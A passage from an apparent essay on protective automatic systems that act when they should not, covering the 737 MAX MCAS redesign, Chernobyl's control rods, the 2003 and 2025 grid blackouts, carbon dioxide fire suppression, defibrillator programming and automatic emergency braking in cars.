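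Those obstacles might have justified a short delay, but they were a poor reason to leave MCAS active. The handling rules protect pilots who fly close to a stall, which is rare, while the known malfunction could affect any flight with a faulty vane. JATR members later recommended that, after a fatal airliner accident, the FAA consider accepting less risk while it waits for a fix.

Regulators grounded the MAX only after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA prohibited further flights in the United States on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site suggested a link to the Lion Air accident.

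### The redesign

The FAA approved the aircraft's return to service in November 2020, after a review that took more than 60,000 staff hours. Boeing had made four main changes to the flight control software.

| Original design | New design | Effect on malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| One false vane could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both vanes and does not act if they disagree | Rarer |
| MCAS could act again after each use of the pilot's trim switch | MCAS acts once, then waits until the angle of attack has returned to a low value | Milder |
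| Each activation moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column | Milder |
| Some computer faults required a quick response from the pilots | The two flight control computers check each other and shut down false stabilizer commands | Rarer and milder |

Boeing set the limit for disagreement between the vanes at 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees, so the new software would have prevented MCAS from acting.

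Because two vanes cannot provide a majority reading, the software has to turn MCAS off when they disagree, even though one may be correct. This makes failure to act more likely. Suppose each vane gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented rate). In the original design, a false reading from the vane in use could trigger MCAS once in 100,000 hours. In the new design, a fault in either vane disables MCAS about once in 50,000 hours. An unneeded activation now requires both vanes to give similar false readings. If their faults are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

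That is an excellent trade for a function whose loss is minor. Even at one loss per 50,000 hours, the function would fail 50 times less often than the one loss per 1,000 hours that Boeing originally allowed. The benefit shrinks if the same problem, such as a repeated calibration error, can affect both vanes. Airlines therefore had to test both vanes with a special fixture before each aircraft returned to service.

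The new limits on authority and repetition still help if the comparison fails. An unneeded activation should now be a single movement that the pilots can counteract with the control column. They no longer have to recognise the fault within four seconds or correct for another activation every few seconds.

EASA looked for ways other than MCAS that the stabilizer might run away, and found that a failure in a bundle of wires could also move it without a command. Better MCAS software alone would not have removed this danger. The original certification rules required the wires to be separated, and Boeing had to separate them before the aircraft returned to service.

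Both agencies also required new procedures and training. EASA's simulator tests had shown that a faulty vane overloaded pilots even leaving MCAS aside, mainly because they had to work through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. EASA let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, and got Boeing to promise to develop a better way of detecting bad vane readings.

### The promised sensor upgrade

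Boeing agreed to introduce the improvement on the 737-10, the largest MAX, and then fit it to aircraft already in service. The FAA certified the 737-10 with the new system on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

The aircraft still has two physical vanes, but the upgrade adds software that checks whether each one behaves as expected. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five such checks. One checks that the vane swings briefly to a high value as the nose rises at take-off. Another checks that the reading is near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A third looks for signs of a bird strike, which can push a vane to a very high reading and cut the current to its heater.

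If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or replaces it with a default value. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the left or right vane. This goes further than comparing the two vanes, which shows only that one of them is wrong. The checks should also prevent many of the false airspeed and altitude readings that confused the accident crews.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s and concluded that the new checks would have caught every vane failure they found. This is strong evidence about known types of failure, though it would be weaker if Boeing had used the same records to design the checks. The search also doesn't show how often the software might reject a healthy vane. A false rejection should do much less harm than a false MCAS activation, though it would still give the crew a fault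 to deal with.

The 737-10 also has a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had asked for one because constant noise and vibration can make it harder to fly safely. Pilots could use the switch by mistake in a real stall, as they could the Trident's lever, but the switch turns off only the warning.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the two deadlines that American law sets for the rest of the fleet. In October 2027, one year after the 737-10's certification, the FAA must stop approving newly built MAXs for flight unless they have both the sensor upgrade and a way to silence the stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent features. In October 2029, three years after the certification, any MAX without these features must stop flying.

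The promised system is now certified, but many existing aircraft may not have it until almost nine years after EASA's report. EASA accepted the delay because it considered the MAX already safe with the redesigned MCAS. That is reasonable for MCAS itself, which false vane data should no longer trigger. But until airlines install the upgrade, false vane data can still activate the stick shaker and cause misleading instrument readings soon after take-off.

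### Should MCAS have existed at all?

One reading of the accidents is that Boeing should never have added MCAS. Even before the crashes, the company rated the loss of MCAS as minor and an unneeded activation as major, so it expected the malfunction to be worse than not having the function. EASA's finding that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS also supports this reading.

Under the alternatives version of the claim from the first section, changing the shape of the aircraft would have been better, since a fixed surface has no sensor that can give a false reading. But Boeing had made aerodynamic changes and still thought it needed MCAS. Further changes might have worked, though they could have added costs and caused other handling problems. Leaving the handling as it was would have required regulators to accept smaller safety margins near a stall on an aircraft that thousands of pilots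 would fly.

The other reading is that MCAS was acceptable in principle, and that Boeing's mistake was to let a false reading from one vane trigger it repeatedly with so much authority. The original version clearly fails the expected-harm test. If the fleet had flown a million hours at about two hours per flight, it had made about half a million flights, and two crashes amount to one per 250,000 flights. JATR's chair put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

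MCAS therefore destroyed aircraft at roughly ten times the usual rate for all causes combined. Two crashes are a small sample, but even if the true rate were ten times lower, MCAS would have had to prevent about as many crashes as normally occur from all causes to offset the crashes it caused. It could not plausibly do that, because it only improves handling near a stall when the pilot is flying manually with the flaps up.

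The redesigned MCAS is harder to judge because its benefit is uncertain. Suppose it prevents one crash per 100 million flight hours (an invented rate). If its unneeded activations destroy no more than one aircraft per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures, it saves at least ten aircraft for each one it destroys. If it prevents only one crash per 10 billion hours, it could destroy more aircraft than it saves at the same failure rate.

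The second reading is still more convincing. The redesign removed the single-vane fault behind both crashes, made any remaining activation much easier to control, and kept the handling margins the rules require. Boeing could have made most of these changes before the first MAX carried passengers. It had already decided that losing MCAS would be a minor problem, so it had little reason not to make MCAS turn itself off whenever the two vanes disagreed.

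## Protective functions in reactors, power grids, fire suppression and heart devices

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so almost any unneeded action by its controls is risky. Most machines on the ground can stop, and their designers often assume that stopping is safe, which is why IEC 61508 uses "safe failure" for a malfunction that shuts a plant down. The assumption usually holds for a lathe or a conveyor belt, but it failed at the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 and on the power grids of North America in 2003 and of Spain and Portugal in 2025. For fire systems and implanted defibrillators, the related assumption is that acting too often is better than too seldom.

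### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown, or scram, stops a reactor by sending neutron-absorbing rods into its core. At Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the rods could speed up the reaction when they first began to move. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described this fault in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and corrected its 1986 account, which had relied on what Soviet experts told it.

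The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a core 7 metres high. Water flowed up through tubes of uranium fuel and boiled, while graphite around the tubes slowed the neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction. In this design the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so replacing it with steam or graphite increased reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow.

Most control rods had an absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when operators raised the absorber. With the rod fully raised, about 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. When the rod started down, the absorber entered the top of the core and reduced reactivity there, but the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom, which raised reactivity there.

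If enough rods were already partly inserted, a scram still reduced reactivity overall. But by the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators had raised nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power for a test. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the middle of the core, and the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, so a drop in reactivity in the upper half could do little to offset a rise in the lower half.

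An operator pressed the scram button at 01:23:40. The rods needed 18 seconds to descend fully, moving at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to clear the water from the bottom of the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, alarms for fast-rising power came on at 01:23:43, with power above 530 megawatts. Power had been about 200 megawatts when the test began. The extra heat boiled more water, and the steam raised reactivity further. Fuel tubes burst, and the rods jammed about halfway down.

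This was harmful correct action, because the rods moved as their designers intended. A person pressed the button, but an automatic scram would have moved the same rods. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers criticised the operators for disabling an automatic trip linked to the turbines, saying the trip would have saved the reactor. By 1992 the advisers thought it might well have destroyed the reactor too, slightly sooner.

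They could not be certain that the rods caused the disaster. They called the effect "probably a decisive contributory factor" and noted that a pump failure or a burst fuel tube could have started a similar surge. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, did name the button press as the event that started the accident. It found nothing in the recorded readings before the press that required anyone to intervene, and it never learned why the operator had pressed the button.

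The commission's case depends on calculations that are very sensitive to their starting conditions. In one, varying the initial distribution of power by up to 20% changed the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting level. Another group confirmed that the rods shifted power to the bottom of the core but thought the surge was too small to damage the fuel without a further cause. The rods could clearly make a dangerous state worse, but it is less clear whether they could have destroyed the reactor by themselves.

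Engineers had known of the effect for more than two years. They measured it in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. They proposed redesigning the rods to remove the water below the graphite and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised changes, but he didn't make them, and the plants didn't adopt the limit. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

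The average harm averted per demand (*b*) for an RBMK scram was presumably well above zero over the years, since operators usually kept enough rods partly inserted, but it was probably negative when nearly all the rods were raised. An assessor who used only the average would have missed the one state in which pressing the button was dangerous. Following the severity version of the claim would be a mistake here, because it would mean rejecting the shutdown system for its worst effect, and a reactor with no emergency shutdown would be worse still.

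Comparing the control rod with its alternatives gives the right answer here, because engineers had already described a better rod. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities modified the rods, installed extra absorbers in the reactor cores and developed a shutdown system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds.

The RBMK's designers had worried about sudden shutdowns for a different reason. According to their documents, these plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids, so in most emergencies the protection system would lower the reactor's power in a controlled way instead of stopping it at once. The Soviet commission objected that this put electricity supply ahead of nuclear safety. The objection is fair, but a large power station that disconnects suddenly can endanger a grid.

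### Relays that disconnect a grid

A protective relay measures the current and voltage at a power line, transformer or generator. If the readings suggest a fault, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the equipment. Without relays, a short circuit could burn out a transformer that takes months to replace, or a fallen wire could stay live in the street.

Engineers judge relays on dependability, which means acting when they should, and security, which means not acting when they should not. More sensitive settings usually make a relay more dependable but less secure. Grid engineers have traditionally leaned towards dependability, because an uncleared fault is destructive and a healthy grid can keep running without any one line.

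When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines. Nobody notices if those lines have spare capacity, but if they are already heavily loaded, their relays may disconnect them too. The harm from an unneeded action, *c*, therefore depends on the condition of the rest of the grid. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless disconnection normally costs €10,000 but one in 10,000 causes a blackout that costs €1 billion. Blackouts then add €100,000 to the average cost, so an assessor who left them out would underestimate *c* by a factor of 11.

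The chance of a needless relay action also grows with the number of relays a disturbance reaches. If it reaches 1,000 relays, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of acting needlessly, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million. In a real disturbance the errors are not independent, because the same abnormal current or voltage reaches many relays with similar settings at the same time.

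#### North America, 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees within about 40 minutes. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, since contact with a tree causes a short circuit. The local control room's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how weak their network had become.

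Then a relay disconnected a fourth line, between the Sammis and Star substations, although the line had no fault. The relay, which served partly as a backup for more distant equipment, detected faults by dividing voltage by current. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so a low ratio indicated a fault. But an overloaded line on a weak grid also has low voltage and high current, so it produces a low ratio too. The task force identified this disconnection as the start of the uncontrolled cascade. Over roughly the next eight minutes, protective devices disconnected hundreds of lines and more than 500 generating units.

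North American standards now generally require relays on major lines to tolerate at least 150% of the line's rated load before disconnecting it. This makes unnecessary disconnections less likely but somewhat reduces the relays' ability to detect distant faults. It also gives operators time to reduce an overload, which a line can usually withstand for minutes, unlike a short circuit.

#### Spain and Portugal, 2025

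At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people. High voltage caused the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, and its summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), calls the event the first of its kind in Europe.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Generators and some other equipment can absorb it and lower the voltage. So when a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, the voltage rises further and threatens the next generator.

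ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of disconnections. At 12:32:57, wind and solar plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and a further 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces one second after that. These losses totaled 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds, about 8% of the Spanish load of 25,638 megawatts that the trade site Digital Substation reports. By 12:33:21, the power lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

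Spain had left very little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. It allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to ENTSO-E, many protection settings also broke the applicable rules or did not suit the grid's needs. A generator that disconnected exactly as its settings required could therefore contribute to the grid's collapse.

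Automatic load shedding also operated in both countries but could not help. When a grid's frequency falls because supply no longer meets demand, load shedding disconnects customers to restore the balance. However, customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and disconnecting it leaves the lines more lightly loaded, so load shedding tends to raise the voltage. Engineers had designed it for power shortages, and it was a poor remedy for one caused by high voltage. The panel recommended that grid operators update their load-shedding plans to handle rapid voltage changes.

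Relays were only part of the problem. Many renewable plants ran in a mode that could not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of that capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. Household solar panels also disconnected. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

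Both blackouts show a weakness in the severity version of the claim. A single solar plant that disconnects needlessly loses some output, while high voltage could wreck its transformer, so the relay easily passes. That comparison is right for one plant but leaves out what happens when hundreds of plants disconnect together. An expected-harm calculation has the same flaw if it covers one relay at a time.

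Removing the relays would be a bad alternative because they protect equipment from high voltage. Digital Substation reports that Portugal restored power in 12 hours and Spain in 16, which would hardly have been possible if the high voltage had destroyed many transformers. It would be better to widen the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage that triggers disconnection, and to have generators automatically absorb more reactive power as voltage rises. The panel considered such solutions already technically feasible.

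### Carbon dioxide in occupied rooms

Some buildings and ships have systems that fill a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire. The gas works mainly by absorbing heat, so the flame can't stay hot enough to burn. It leaves no residue and doesn't conduct electricity, which makes it useful in engine rooms and around electrical equipment.

In *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined the danger these systems pose to people. A room-flooding system needs a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 34% to extinguish a fire, but people lose consciousness and die within a minute of breathing air with more than 17%. The system is therefore lethal to anyone still in the room even when it works correctly, and so is an unneeded discharge.

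The EPA found 62 incidents in which these systems had killed or injured people, with 119 deaths and 152 injuries. Of these, 51 incidents, 72 deaths and 145 injuries occurred in 1975 or later. The deaths before 1975 include 20 in England whose cause the EPA could not establish. The true numbers are probably higher, because nobody had to report such accidents and records of fire deaths seldom show whether the smoke or the gas was responsible.

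Of the 35 incidents that the EPA sorted by cause, 17 were accidental discharges during maintenance and only five were deliberate discharges during a fire. On one US Navy supply ship, a worker repairing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the valve that released the gas. Two sailors died aboard the USS Sumter in 1992 while servicing the system in a paint locker, after the team skipped three of the four preliminary safety steps. In 1998, a system at a government laboratory in Idaho discharged during routine work on electrical breakers, killing one person and injuring 13.

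This pattern affects how an assessor should estimate *c*. Suppose people occupy an engine-control room for 1% of the year. If accidental discharges happened at random, only one in 100 would happen with anyone inside. But if workers cause most discharges, people are present at most of them, and an assessor who assumed random timing could underestimate *c* by a factor of nearly 100. Boeing's thousandfold reduction for MCAS rested on a similar assumption of independence.

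The EPA did not count the lives or property that carbon dioxide saved, so its figures cannot show whether the systems do net harm. The systems are heavily used. One aluminium company recorded about 600 discharges a year, although many systems in that industry aim the gas at a machine instead of filling a room. In an empty room, the gas protects equipment and keeps the fire from spreading, with little risk to anyone unless it leaks into a neighbouring space. In an occupied room, the severity version makes good sense, because people can walk away from a small fire, but the gas may make them collapse before they can leave.

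The safeguards in the EPA's review mostly try to keep people and gas apart:

- American workplace rules require an alarm before the discharge and enough delay for people to leave.
- On passenger ships under US Coast Guard rules, larger systems must wait at least 20 seconds after the alarm, and the crew must operate two separate controls to release the gas.
- The main American standard, NFPA 12, requires a lock-out, a device that blocks the discharge while people unfamiliar with the system are in the room.
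- The 2000 edition of NFPA 12 added a requirement to evacuate the room before anyone tests or services the system.

A delay gives the fire another 20 seconds to grow, which lowers *b* slightly, but it greatly reduces the chance of killing someone. It works best for a planned discharge, but the EPA suspected that an alarm would protect people less from an accidental release, such as when a worker kicks a valve. The lock-out and the evacuation rule work better against accidental releases.

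A lock-out deliberately turns off the protection while people are present. The FAA rejects a similar lock-out for stick pushers near the ground, because pilots there have no time to recover from a stall without help. People in an engine room, however, can usually see or smell a fire, leave, and then release the gas from outside.

Strict control of installation may help as much as any device. Germany had many carbon dioxide systems, most of them automatic, even in occupied spaces, yet a thorough search found only one accident that did not involve a fire. Only certified specialists could install the systems, and an independent body had to approve each one. The EPA thought this might explain the good record, though German data on deaths during fires were too poor to complete the comparison. Elsewhere, accidents have continued despite the rules. WorkBoat reports a US Coast Guard safety alert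 about two accidental releases that put the Coast Guard's own inspectors at risk.

Halon 1301 puts out fires at concentrations much safer for people than those carbon dioxide requires, but it damages the ozone layer, and the United States ended its production from January 1994. The EPA wrote its review partly because it feared that people used to halon would switch to carbon dioxide without understanding the danger. In Wiener's terms, carbon dioxide poisoning was a countervailing risk of protecting the ozone layer. Under the alternatives version, the remedy that is best for the people in the room may be unacceptable for another reason, such as ozone damage.

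### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart through a wire and treats dangerously fast rhythms with a burst of small, rapid pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or a strong shock. The most important rhythm it treats is ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated because the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood.

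Other fast rhythms are harder to classify. Ventricular tachycardia also begins in the main chambers, but it may be harmless or deadly and often stops by itself. A fast rhythm from the upper chambers can trigger an ICD too, although the patient doesn't need its treatment. Doctors call such treatment inappropriate therapy, a form of unneeded action.

Doctors once programmed ICDs to act early, at fairly low heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they knew this caused more inappropriate shocks but thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death. An analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, then linked inappropriate shocks to twice the risk of death. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* gives possible reasons: a shock can weaken the heart muscle,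 set off a new abnormal rhythm or lead to a blood clot. But sicker hearts may simply receive more shocks, so the link did not prove that the shocks caused the deaths.

#### The MADIT-RIT trial

The cardiologist Arthur Moss and colleagues tested the question directly in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had never had a life-threatening ventricular rhythm to one of three ICD programmes. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device began treatment.

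| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The high-rate programme did not treat slower rhythms, and the delayed programme gave most rhythms time to end by themselves. Moss and colleagues followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years.

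Patients with the high-rate programme had a first inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the rate seen with conventional programming. The hazard ratio, which compares how often an event happens in two groups over the same time, was 0.21. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* also reports that these patients' risk of death from any cause was less than half as high, with a hazard ratio of 0.45. The delayed programme reduced inappropriate therapy almost as much, with a ratio of 0.24. Its ratio for deaths was 0.56, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

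Appropriate therapy also became less common, and this did not harm patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) took this as a sign that many slower ventricular tachycardias end on their own. Some treatments counted as successes under the conventional programme had therefore been unnecessary. In terms of the formula, doctors had overestimated both the number of demands, *d*, and the benefit of acting on them, *b*. Raising the threshold made the device miss more of these "demands", but many had needed no response.

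Because the trial assigned programmes at random, it is much stronger evidence than the earlier link between shocks and deaths. It is direct evidence that making a protective function act less often can save lives. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers designed the trial mainly to measure inappropriate therapy and few patients died in any group. The College called the results "hypothesis generating" and wanted further study. It also suggested that pacing might do harm, so needless shocks may not account for all of the extra deaths.

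#### Later evidence and practice

Other studies support longer waits. In the ADVANCE III trial, one group's ICDs acted after 30 of 40 beats were fast, and the other group's acted after 18 of 24. At 200 beats per minute, 30 beats take 9 seconds and 18 take 5.4 seconds. The longer wait led to fewer inappropriate shocks and no increase in fainting. The earlier PREPARE study had found that less aggressive settings cut the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17% to 9%, according to the review *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*.

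That review also cautions against counting every successful treatment as a life saved. Ending a ventricular tachycardia shows that the device works, but the patient might have survived without the treatment. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad's monitored car might have avoided a crash without its monitor's intervention.

*The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports on a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute, a higher threshold than in MADIT-RIT. About 3.5% of patients a year received appropriate therapy and 2% received inappropriate therapy. Only 1.9% had symptoms from untreated ventricular rhythms between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show that 220 is a better threshold than 200.

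Its figures do allow a rough check of whether the device prevents more deaths than it causes. If only half of the appropriate treatments prevented a death, the device would prevent 1.75 deaths a year among 100 patients. Inappropriate therapy, which two of those patients received, would have to kill about seven in eight of its recipients to cancel that benefit, and needless shocks are far less deadly than that.

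Practice has changed accordingly. For patients like those in MADIT-RIT, a 2015 consensus statement from four heart-rhythm societies recommended a treatment threshold between 185 and 200 beats per minute and a wait of at least six to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treating. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* describes similar advice given to doctors in a Japanese registry after the trial. With modern settings, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*.

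The severity version could not have guided any of these choices. In all three MADIT-RIT programmes, a needless shock could, at worst, start a fatal rhythm. The programmes differed in how often they acted and how much good each action did, and only the expected-harm version includes those differences. Under the alternatives version, the conventional programme was unjustified even if it saved more people than it killed, because the same device did better with different settings. For patients who already had an ICD, doctors could change those settings without another operation.

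## Automatic braking and stopping in cars and driverless taxis

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is close and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. As with an implanted defibrillator, its designers have to choose how much evidence the system requires before it acts. If it requires too little, the car brakes hard with nothing ahead and the car behind may hit it, but if it requires too much, the car brakes late or not at all.

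### When the software brakes

Most AEB systems use a camera, a radar or both. A radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the delay of the echo and its speed from the change in frequency. It works in the dark but detects shape only roughly, so a steel plate or an overhead sign may look like a stopped car. A camera shows shapes, which software sorts into cars, pedestrians and other objects, but glare, darkness and shadows can cause errors. If designers require both sensors to agree, the car brakes needlessly less often but more often fails to brake when it should.

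The software divides the distance to the object by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a stopped lorry, has 1.5 seconds left.

A car moving at speed *v* with braking *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking at least v/2a before it would otherwise hit the object ahead. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds before impact at 40 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must start braking while the object is further away and harder to identify, and when the driver may still be about to steer around it. A driver who closes in on a slow car before overtaking can look much like one who hasn't seen it.

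Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a crash will follow unless the car brakes. Braking averts harm *b* if the estimate is right and causes harm *c* if the road is clear. Braking is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (b + c)

If a missed crash is nine times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p*, the probability of a crash if it doesn't brake, is above 10%. When *p* is just above 10%, about nine in ten stops would be needless, but braking would still be better than not braking. An AEB system that never braked needlessly would almost certainly miss crashes it could have prevented.

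### Crashes prevented

The best evidence of AEB's benefit comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%. The overall reduction rose from 44% for older generations to 53% for newer ones.

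Braking for pedestrians and cyclists has been much less effective, reducing the relevant injury crashes by 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few of them for a reliable figure.

PARTS knew whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether the AEB was switched on at the time of the crash. The benefit of a working system is therefore probably somewhat larger than these figures show.

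The figures don't subtract crashes in which a car braked needlessly and was hit from behind, and these crashes could even inflate the apparent benefit. PARTS used quasi-induced exposure, a method that compares the crashes a feature should prevent with crashes it shouldn't affect. Such studies often use crashes in which the car was hit from behind for comparison. If needless braking made those crashes 2% more common, a true reduction of 48.1% would appear as 49.1%, a small error that hides the added crashes.

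### Braking for nothing

NHTSA investigates needless braking mainly through complaints from owners and reports from manufacturers. The table gives the counts from three investigations.

| Vehicles | What applied the brakes | Vehicles covered | Reports | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | Cruise control and driver assistance | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | AEB | 295,000 | 475 | 3 |
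| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–2022 | AEB | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |

The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation into what drivers called "phantom braking". Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, although it didn't rule out a defect.

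The truck investigation had far fewer reports, but about one in 14 involved a crash, and one report involved a death. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the manufacturer, Daimler, said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Truck drivers may report only the worst events, or a truck that brakes suddenly may be more dangerous to the traffic behind it. Either way, the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm.

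Some of the same truck models had a different AEB system, Wabco OnGuard, with a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that Daimler's own systems could do better, unless OnGuard's rate is lower because it misses more real hazards. NHTSA gives no figures on missed hazards.

A larger Honda investigation covers the CR-V and Accord. NHTSA opened it in 2022 with 278 complaints, six of which alleged a crash. By April 2024, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore had no reported crash, perhaps because the braking hurt someone in the car.

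NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records that owners of the Honda Insight and Passport often said dealers couldn't reproduce the unneeded braking or called it normal operation. Honda said some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Both could be right, because a system can work as specified and still brake when there is no hazard. ISO 21448 addresses this problem.

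Automotive Fleet reports that Nissan recalled more than 100,000 Rogues in 2018 after drivers described similar braking errors. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking.

### Comparing the two

The Insight and Passport figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose that without AEB, one in 200 of the 295,000 cars would run into the vehicle ahead each year, causing 1,475 crashes. If AEB prevented the average share that PARTS found, it would prevent about 720 of those crashes a year, or 2,900 over four years.

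NHTSA had reports of three crashes allegedly caused by needless braking. Even if owners reported only one such crash in 100, the true number would be about 300, roughly a tenth of the number prevented. The comparison treats all crashes as equally harmful and applies an industry average to two models, so the ratio is imprecise. But crashes from needless braking would have to be enormously under-reported, or far more harmful than those prevented, to outweigh the benefit.

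Pedestrian braking has a smaller margin because it prevents a much smaller share of the relevant crashes. The complaint totals don't separate false braking for pedestrians from false braking for vehicles, so a favourable result for AEB as a whole could hide a poor one for pedestrian braking.

### The American braking standard

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. According to the eCFR's unofficial but continuously updated online copy, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, AEB must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In tests, the car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver does. Some pedestrian tests are run in the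 dark.

The standard also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long, of the kind road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

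This limit allows noticeable braking. A car that slowed at 0.2 g for three seconds would pass despite losing about 21 km/h. The mildest braking in the typical Tesla complaints, a loss of 10 mph over three seconds (about 0.15 g), would also pass.

Each run starts five seconds before the obstacle, about 111 metres away, so one run of each kind covers less than half a kilometre altogether. The tests therefore can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary driving. They use scenes likely to confuse sensors, so passing them is more informative than driving the same distance on an empty road. But the test conditions exclude rain, fog, low sun ahead and overhead signs or bridges, which are some of the most obvious sources of error.

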